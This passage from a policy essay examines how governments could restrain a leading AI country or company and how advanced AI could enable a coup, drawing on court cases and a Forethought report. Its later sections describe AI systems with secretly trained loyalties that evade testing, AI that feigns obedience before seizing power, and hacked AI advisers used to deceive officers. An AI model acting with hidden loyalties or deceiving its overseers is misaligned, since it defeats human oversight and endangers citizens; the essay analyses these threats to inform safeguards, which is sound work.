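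Payments from AI revenue would therefore be a weak guarantee. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, writes that rewards tend to work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards give the recipient a reason not to attack, but they don't give a dominant leader a reason to keep paying. Access to the leader's AI has the same weakness if the AI runs on the leader's servers, because the leader can switch it off. A rival with its own chips and its own copy of the model could keep using it even if the leader cut off access. But the copy would become outdated if the leader kept improving its AI. Handing it over might also arm an enemy, so the leader would probably offer something less useful.

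Verification of computing power has to work before anyone gains a decisive advantage, because a leader that already had one could expel the inspectors. Before then, inspectors could look for large data centres, monitor their electricity use and check what their chips are doing, which should give other countries a warning. That warning may be enough in a trust dilemma, where each country only wants to know that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if the other country would punish cheating in time.

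Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They rely on a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are more pessimistic about AI in general. In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI often look identical and are found throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to be sure of compliance would also see military and commercial secrets. The negotiators of the Baruch Plan had much the same difficulty with atomic plants.

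Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. That would help with weapons, but it would not show whether a civilian laboratory was about to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman's narrower target is more promising for that, although they admit inspections would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Patell and Guest point out that a rival also needs to know that no secret system exists elsewhere, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

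A jointly governed project could remain under joint control after it succeeded if no member could run or improve the system alone. The members would have to divide the chips, staff and authority to use the system among several countries. If most of the chips were in the United States, Washington could take over the project just when it became valuable. A member that left with a copy of the model and enough chips to run it would have much the same advantage as a country that had won the race alone. Mueller suggests that even a project without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. But an ally with a vote and no control over the chips would have little influence after a breakthrough.

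Limits on military use are easier to agree on but also easier to abandon, because a government that can order its forces not to strike first can also cancel the order. The human control that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on in November 2026 would not prevent trampling, because a human could decide to do it. Laws that require Congress's consent are stronger, since they would slow down a president whose intentions had changed, but they work only if Congress and the courts can still stop a president who controls very powerful AI.

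Protecting rivals' nuclear deterrents is the most promising of these guarantees, because a rival keeps its own weapons and doesn't have to trust the leader. The leader can help by not building systems meant to destroy those weapons or stop them in flight. This has precedents in the Cold War. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike.

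The leader would also have to tolerate its rival's precautions, even though some of them look aggressive. China might build more mobile missiles and decoys. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, relays a suggestion that it could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy can hunt them. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one somewhat more promising. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first.

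This guarantee would fail if AI could disable nuclear weapons after all, and it does nothing for countries without them.

### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Some analysts at RAND want to make the transition to advanced AI safer without threats of sabotage like those in MAIM. Mazarr's strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", includes commitments not to attack, but he admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for these to be enough. He would add visible restraint in using new AI capabilities, cooperation against dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and much better intelligence about the other side's progress. Each country would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and would protect its AI industry, its infrastructure and its ability to retaliate.

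Frelinger and Mueller intend their "AGI Rideout" strategy to work whatever course the race takes, not to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders as many choices as possible afterwards.

Both strategies avoid the need to identify when a rival's research becomes intolerable. Much of the spending would also help protect against criminals and accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can help a country compete, because long-run success depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, a country that raced ahead and suffered repeated disasters could end up behind a more careful one.

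However, resilience and reassurance can conflict. A leader could reassure its rivals by leaving its data centres open to attack, so they could punish it for misbehaving. Mueller observes that a country can't maximise both protection and vulnerability. He would rather look for measures that protect AI projects without giving their owner much new offensive power. But if both countries also invest enough to avoid falling behind, each may still think the other is racing.

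Mazarr designed his strategy for a gradual transition. If an intelligence explosion produced new weapons faster than anyone could build defences, his strategy would be much less reassuring to the country that was behind.

The United States could reduce that danger by helping its rivals become more resilient too. If its AI found a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals and power stations used, the government could report the flaw instead of keeping it for a future attack. American intelligence agencies would lose some opportunities to spy, and China would have to trust the repair enough to install it. But once China had installed and checked the repair, a later president could not take it back.

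## What can governments do when the leader is a company?

When one AI company pulls ahead, its competitors may be as alarmed as any foreign government. OpenAI exists partly because its founders were afraid of Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December. A few months later Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

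By September 2017 the founders were also afraid of each other. OpenAI says its research that year had shown that building AGI would take billions of dollars, and the founders were negotiating over a new company structure. Musk wanted to be chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which he had feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create. Musk called their email "the final straw". One of Musk's associates reported that Altman had admitted losing much of Sutskever's and Brockman's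 trust too.

The founders' lawyers and publicists helped decide which emails the public saw. But the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, so the emails are better evidence of what they feared than anything they have said since.

### Does another competitor help?

OpenAI began as a rival to Google, and Musk eventually started a rival to OpenAI. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI complained that he had "started a competitor" and then sued it. Former OpenAI employees had already founded Anthropic in 2021. Each new company made the company people already feared less likely to win, but people then had to worry about the new one too.

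Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the extra competition hurts safety and how trustworthy the new founder is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one laboratory is certain to build AGI first. It has a 5 percent chance of losing control of the system and, if it keeps control, a 30 percent chance that its leaders abuse their power. The chance of a bad outcome is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 34 percent. Now someone who puts his own chance of abusing the power at 10 percent starts a competitor that is equally likely to win. By his estimate, the average risk of abuse falls to 20 percent. If the race raises the risk of losing control to 10 percent, the total risk falls to 28 percent. If the race raises it to 20 percent, the total rises to 36 percent. And if the founder is in fact no more trustworthy than his rival, the new company increases the total risk, because the race makes losing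 control more likely without making abuse less likely.

Founders are poor judges of their own trustworthiness. Musk's colleagues disagreed with him about his after working with him for less than two years.

Competition also makes it harder for any one company to pressure a government, because the government can buy from others, and this turned out to matter in 2026.

### The means of control

Governments have many ways to control a company on their own territory.

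| Power | Use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying, or make suppliers stop | The company's other customers; the government's own need for the product |
| Licensing | Forbid training or release without permission | Needs a law; fear of falling behind other countries |
| Export and security law | Cut off foreign users, or compel supply | Courts; harm to domestic industry |
| Audits | Find out what the company is doing | Auditors' skill, independence and instructions |
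| Antitrust | Block mergers or split the company | Cases take years |
| Seizure or part-ownership | Direct the company's work | Courts and legislatures; staff may leave |

Refusing to buy from a rich company is a weak threat on its own. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so the agreement was worth at most about 0.2 percent of annual revenue each year.

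Antitrust law could do much more damage, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge decided on remedies in September 2025, without breaking the company up. If AI progress speeds up as much as some people expect, the technology would be very different by the time a case like that ended.

Seizing a company is faster, but legally risky. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Buying part of a company is easier to arrange. The US government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025. Part-ownership may give officials information and influence, but a government that owns shares in the leading AI company also profits from its lead.

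Licensing would be the most direct way to stop a dangerous project before it started. The United States does not require a federal licence to train advanced AI. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for evaluating new models with their developers. A government that believes it is in a race with China will be reluctant to make its own companies wait for permission.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

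The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented test of these powers so far, because both sides had to explain themselves in court. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

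Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. If he is right about the law, "all lawful uses" would permit surveillance that no legislature has considered.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology. Some of the evidence supports this worry. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An officer under fire would hardly have time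 to do that.

But the restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or switch off a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had ignored the terms and Anthropic had found out, the company's main remedies would have been to sue or to stop supplying new models.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as indispensable rather than too dangerous to use, and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

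Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic would still have to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. The order to contractors was a far greater threat than the lost contract. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the measures could have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government can therefore do a company a lot of harm through procurement if it controls what its suppliers buy as well as what it buys itself.

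### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin blocked the measures in March, writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law before her covered the risk of sabotage by an adversary, and she found no evidence of such a risk. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

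The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing military AI "during an active military conflict". In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

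Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the two courts could reach different results without contradicting each other. The majority in Washington held that the second law requires no hostile intent, only a reasonable fear by the Pentagon that Claude might not work when soldiers needed it. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had once refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law, like the first, requires hostile intent.

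Lin had read similar evidence differently. The refusals she examined occurred when the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei also told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation in question.

For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems, but it can't bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude for government work still face legal risk and disruption. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks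 a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The courts limited what the government could do to Anthropic, but they did not decide how the military may use AI. Lin said the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier. By May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's founders had wanted competition as protection against one powerful company, but it also helped the Pentagon get around a company's limits on military power.

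Replacing Claude was still awkward. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan repost, cites CNBC as reporting that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which would be much broader limits than the two restrictions described in Lin's order.

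The Pentagon had a fair objection to a company setting rules for the armed forces. But winning the dispute would also have given it a very capable AI limited only by the law, even when used on Americans. Congress could address both concerns by deciding which uses of the AI to allow, so that neither a chief executive nor a cabinet secretary has the final say.

### Who gets the most dangerous models?

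While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk, other parts of the government were eager to work with it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. It later gave government partners access too.

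According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos while the White House budget office prepared rules to let other agencies use it. Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive" in a declaration. In May, even Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

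Limiting access was probably sensible, since a general release could have helped criminals break into hospitals and banks. But it meant that Anthropic, a private company, chose whose computers would become safer first. Anyone left out, including most foreign governments, had to wait for the company to grant them access or for one of its partners to make repairs.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a safer related model, to the public. According to Harris and Cho, the US Commerce Department ordered the company three days later to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, perhaps because it had no quick way to tell which ones were foreign nationals. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

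That order was probably the strongest use of state power over an AI company in 2026. It cut off all paying customers from two leading models for up to eighteen days, without a new law or a trial. But it targeted foreigners and let Anthropic keep the models, so it would have done little to stop a company that wanted to use its best system itself.

In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It gave the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that its model had crossed it and chose the exceptions. The British government's AI Security Institute did test a version of Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, which gave one government an independent view of what OpenAI was withholding.

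Restricted release keeps dangerous tools from criminals, but it also leaves the strongest tools with the developer and its chosen partners. Someone worried mainly about terrorism should want very few people to have the unrestricted model, while someone worried about a company or a government seizing control should want enough independent defenders to have it that nobody could use it against all the others. One compromise would be to let an outside body choose the defenders, including some abroad, under rules that neither the company nor any single government could change alone.

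### Promises and laws

On 29 September, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord calls for controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that they work, outside audits, and safety reviews by company boards. No law requires the companies to keep these commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

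Audits could still catch careless companies, and a company that threw out its auditor would attract attention. The dangers named in the Accord include hacking and biological and chemical threats. Its auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But if a company's leaders intended to use their AI to take power, a system that helped them would be working as intended and could pass the audit. To detect this, an auditor would need to know who can give orders to the most capable models, whether anyone can secretly remove their safeguards, and what the company uses them for internally.

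Five days after the signing, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three others. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Trump said its task was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It is also supposed to consult consumers and religious groups, and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027.

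Two of the Force's leaders have other duties that fit badly with leading it. Michael is still fighting Anthropic on the Pentagon's behalf. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. In late September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Such an inquiry can force companies to hand over documents, so it may become a real check on them. But Ferguson must now also keep those companies ahead of the rest of the world. A company that expects to need the president's goodwill might also settle quickly and criticise less.

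The Accord mostly leaves companies to check themselves, whereas the Force gives the White House more influence over several agencies at once. The Force could make federal policy less contradictory than it was in the spring, when the government was both banning and courting Anthropic. It could also help one president use every agency against one company.

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and a company can't withdraw from a law as it could from the Accord. But Congress could override state laws, and the White House wants light regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the Accord's launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Illinois has no army or intelligence service to equip with AI, so of all the governments discussed here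 it has the least to gain from a company's power and is the easiest to believe when it says it only wants oversight.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce serious risks, and limit a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.4 billion for a company with revenue of $47 billion. Like the EU's other leverage, these powers work only on a company that still needs customers in Europe.

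The EU's rules also exempt AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. European officials can therefore check private power over consumers and businesses much better than a partnership between an American company and the Pentagon. Because no European company leads in AI, the Commission is unlikely to gain control of the power it regulates, though European governments would surely like better access to it.

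### A company that refused to obey

Nobody has found an AI company trying to seize power, so all these cases involve companies that obeyed the law and wanted to keep their customers. Anthropic switched off its models when the Commerce Department told it to restrict them. It challenged the Pentagon in court, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Governments evidently have considerable power over a company like that, but it is much less clear what they could do to one that lied to its auditors, kept its best model secret and no longer needed revenue.

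Such a company would still be vulnerable in some ways, because its data centres would be on some government's territory and need a lot of electricity, and its executives could go to prison. A government that noticed the danger in time could send in the police and cut the power. In 2026, though, governments learned about the most capable models largely from the companies that made them.

Speed would also matter. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. In an intelligence explosion, a company could get far ahead in that time. Lin's first ruling took less than a month, but her final judgment took more than five months, and the appeals are ongoing.

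Dependence might be less dangerous than it sounds, at least for models that run on the government's own systems. Anthropic could not alter or disable the copies of Claude that the military already had, so a company in that position couldn't simply turn the army's AI against the government, though it might have trained a secret loyalty into the model beforehand. The greater difficulty is that a government that broke with its supplier would be left with old models while the company kept improving new ones. Having several suppliers would help, as it helped the Pentagon, unless one company was so far ahead that the others' models were not useful substitutes.

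If everything else failed, a government could take the company over. That would end the company's bid, but whoever controlled the government would have the company's chips, models and perhaps staff. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, he gave them back, but a president who had seized a company with superintelligence would have much less reason to do so.

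## Who would resist a seizure of power at home?

A president who took over an AI company and ignored a court order to give it back would still need a lot of help. Police would have to keep the owners out, engineers run the data centres, and officials keep paying them. Judges have no soldiers to enforce their rulings, but a president's orders also depend on other people's obedience. Even dictators rely on soldiers to use force for them, civil servants to carry out their decisions, and workers to keep the economy going.

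In an April 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could change this by letting a small group, or even one person, take over a country with hardly any human supporters. Whether that is plausible depends on how people have stopped past seizures of power by refusing to cooperate, and on whether AI could make their cooperation unnecessary.

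### Why officers join a coup

The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. After studying 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and conducting 300 hours of interviews with participants, he rejected, in *Seizing power*, the explanations that the side with more guns or the side with more support wins.

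During a coup, officers try to guess which side the others will choose, because those who end up on the losing side may face prison or a firing squad. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their decision (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). Beth Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that coups are rarely bloody because officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause or fire on their own army.

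Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer prefers the government to the rebels. Being on the winning side is worth 10 to him if the government wins and 6 if the rebels win, and being on the losing side means prison, which is worth −20. If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, joining it is worth 6*p* − 20(1 − *p*) and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*. Joining is better for him if *p* is above about 0.54. The threshold would be 0.5 if he didn't care who governed, so his preference makes little difference. But if he hated the rebels so much that serving them was as bad as prison, he would gain nothing by joining at any odds.

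Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They seize a radio station for the same purpose, and Singh thinks they should use the broadcast to announce that they have won instead of explaining why they are right. Coups by generals succeed more often than coups by captains because generals have more influence over what other officers hear.

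The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side portrayed them as decrepit old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters became so unsure of their soldiers that they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

Orbach doubts that politics matters as little as Singh thinks and points out that seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely took place in Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win until the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to suppress the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

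These cases are compatible with the coordination theory if officers' beliefs about what is right affect what they expect each other to do. An officer who thinks his colleagues are loyal to the emperor, or to the constitution, will expect a coup to fail. Forethought gives much the same reason why coup attempts are rare in mature democracies.

### When the public refuses

Ordinary people have more influence over removing a ruler who is already in place than over stopping a coup in its first hours. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, examined 565 campaigns since 1900 that sought to overthrow a government or win independence. About 51 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth counts a campaign as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

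Large movements succeed partly because the people a ruler depends on stop cooperating. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd, as Chenoweth recounts in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid.

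The comparison with armed campaigns is less secure than it looks. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-examined the data behind Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book comparing the two. Failed peaceful campaigns attract less attention than failed armed ones, so researchers are more likely to have missed them. Adding one failed peaceful campaign to the data would, on average, overturn the book's main statistical finding. Dworschak doesn't claim that civil resistance is ineffective. For a country facing a seizure of power, the comparison matters less than whether unarmed people can win at all. They evidently can, but if the later data also omit failed peaceful campaigns, the 51 percent success rate is too high.

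The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen, from 65 percent in the 1990s to below 34 percent since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010.

In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements, which had become smaller and relied too much on street protests organised online. By 2025 Chenoweth put more weight on a fall in defections, especially by security forces. Governments have trained soldiers and police not to sympathise with crowds, purged officers whose loyalty they doubted, and brought in foreigners. Saudi Arabia, for example, sent troops to Bahrain, who were much less likely than local forces to have relatives among the protesters.

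Bahrain is also the main exception to the "3.5 percent rule", the claim that no government has survived once 3.5 percent of its people joined a movement's peak event. More than 6 percent of Bahrainis joined their movement at its peak, and it failed. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, says the figure describes past movements and warns activists not to treat it as a guarantee. Most successful movements never reached it. Harvard Magazine adds Brunei as a second exception and notes that 3.5 percent of Americans is nearly 12 million people. A crowd that large usually shows that a movement is well organised and has wide support, which helps it win over soldiers and officials. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, there would be fewer people to win over, and the old percentages would be of little use.

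### Whose refusal would stop mattering?

Forethought's argument is about AI far more capable than today's. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. The report identifies three things that would then make a coup easier.

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. If robots that obey the head of state replace soldiers, soldiers can no longer protect people by refusing to fire. The leader could also replace tax officials who won't harass his opponents and power workers who threaten to strike. His supporters would lose their leverage over him once machines could do their jobs. This might happen in a democracy without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, the army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law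 and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

AI could also have hidden loyalties, and then generals and officials would have no chance to refuse, because they would think the systems worked for them. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could have it make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some of them were running the army's weapons. Forethought says developers can already train AI to deceive users about its intentions, but only crudely, and today it would be very hard to train a prominent model this way without colleagues noticing.

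Finally, a few people could have access to much more capable AI than everyone else. They could then do without the weapons scientists, programmers and political advisers who might otherwise expose them. Rival companies, regulators and opposition parties could still object, but they would lack AI good enough to detect or counter the plot.

Exclusive access to advanced AI would be dangerous even without a robot army. The report describes a scenario in which most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser and use it to tell all personnel at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would be what Singh calls "making a fact", but with a more effective tool than a television station. Turkish officers in 2016 could hear Erdoğan as well as the rebels, whereas a trusted AI adviser could give every officer the same false account of what the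 others were doing.

The hacking in such scenarios became easier to imagine after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at exploiting software flaws. With its help, a smaller group might be able to disrupt a country's communications at a critical moment. Plotters would also have a reason to bribe, threaten or infiltrate whoever controls access to the model. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing one, and plotters can't take over an autonomous army by hacking before such an army exists.

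### The fall of Project Prometheus

One of Forethought's fictional scenarios includes all three dangers. In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn superintelligence into a weapon, so he orders his AI to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. These systems pass rigorous security tests, and the military installs them in drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

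The scenario doesn't say who might have stopped him, but people could have objected at several points.

| Moment | Who could object | What they could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Government creates a single project | Congress, courts, AI companies | Keep several developers, or divide authority over the project |
| AI replaces the researchers | Researchers, Reeves's superiors | Keep different people in charge of different stages |
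| Reeves orders hidden loyalties | Perhaps only the AI | Refuse or alert outsiders, if trained to |
| Outside experts test the systems | Testers | Little, because they can't detect the loyalty |
| Military installs the systems | Generals, Congress, the president | Insist on other suppliers or human soldiers |
| Robots surround the White House | Military leaders | Nothing, because the machines ignore them |

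Refusing to go along with a seizure of power through AI is most effective near the beginning, when nobody has broken the law and the decisions are about budgets, staffing and procurement. In an ordinary coup, refusal is often most effective at the end, when a soldier is ordered to fire and can see whom he would be shooting. But early in an AI takeover, a researcher who objected to being replaced by an AI would seem to be protecting her salary, and a member of Congress who wanted two AI projects instead of one would seem to be wasting money during a race with China.

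The story also stops on the day of the coup. Reeves would then have to govern more than 300 million people, most of whom never agreed to his "more rational governance structure". They could make that very difficult with a general strike if they still ran the power stations, hospitals and food supply, but a strike would do him little harm if his AI ran those services.

### Objections

Armies may automate slowly, because they are cautious about new weapons and generals have little reason to buy machines that would replace them. Forethought expects competition between countries to overcome this caution, especially if AI systems start inventing weapons much faster than people can. It also argues that a coup doesn't need a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

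That reply is weaker than it looks. If Singh is right, a few battalions are often enough for a coup because other officers think resistance is hopeless and stay out. Officers might do the same if faced with a few thousand obedient robots, but they might also expect their colleagues to fight a coup that had almost no human supporters. In that case, a small robot force would need to be strong enough to beat the rest of the army, or the plotters would need to be very good at deceiving the army. Slow automation would make a sudden robot coup less likely, but an elected leader could still use AI for surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecutions while human soldiers stayed in their barracks.

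Several competing developers might also keep each other in check. Forethought agrees that a single project would be much more dangerous, but it expects the number of leading developers to fall. Training is becoming more expensive, the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the leading developers for security reasons. Even if several remain, a few executives or officials could control the best systems within each.

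Competition among companies protects a country better against a disloyal company than against its own president. If five companies supply the army with robots and each builds them to obey the president, he controls all the robots. A company that refused to build them that way could lose the business to one that agreed.

An AI coup would also depend on chips, factories, fuel and spare parts, which people now supply and could withhold. Forethought responds with a scenario in which a company automates its own work and then physical labour, earns trillions of dollars, and fills factories with robots that can do almost any job. When officials worried about its monopoly try to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make tiny drones to neutralise the country's military and political leaders. The company doesn't need to hide the factories, because they are useful for ordinary business until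 they start making weapons.

This answers the objection only if the company can get very far before anyone stops it. The company might keep its purpose secret, but nobody could miss factories on that scale, and in the scenario the government notices but acts too late. A coup that used equipment the army already owned would depend less on new supplies, because it might be over in a day. Holding the country for years would be harder if the machines needed parts that foreign suppliers could refuse to send.

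The AI systems used in a coup might themselves disobey. A leader is unlikely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable, but AI that only pretends to obey might fool him. Forethought thinks such a coup might work at first, until the AI took power for itself.

### Keeping refusal possible

Most of Forethought's proposed safeguards are meant to restore some of the refusals that AI would remove. It wants developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security measures or plant hidden loyalties. It also says no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders should pass through several officers or need several senior officials' approval. A more speculative proposal would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home and leave any human uprising to the human army, whose soldiers might still refuse to fire on a crowd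 that includes their relatives.

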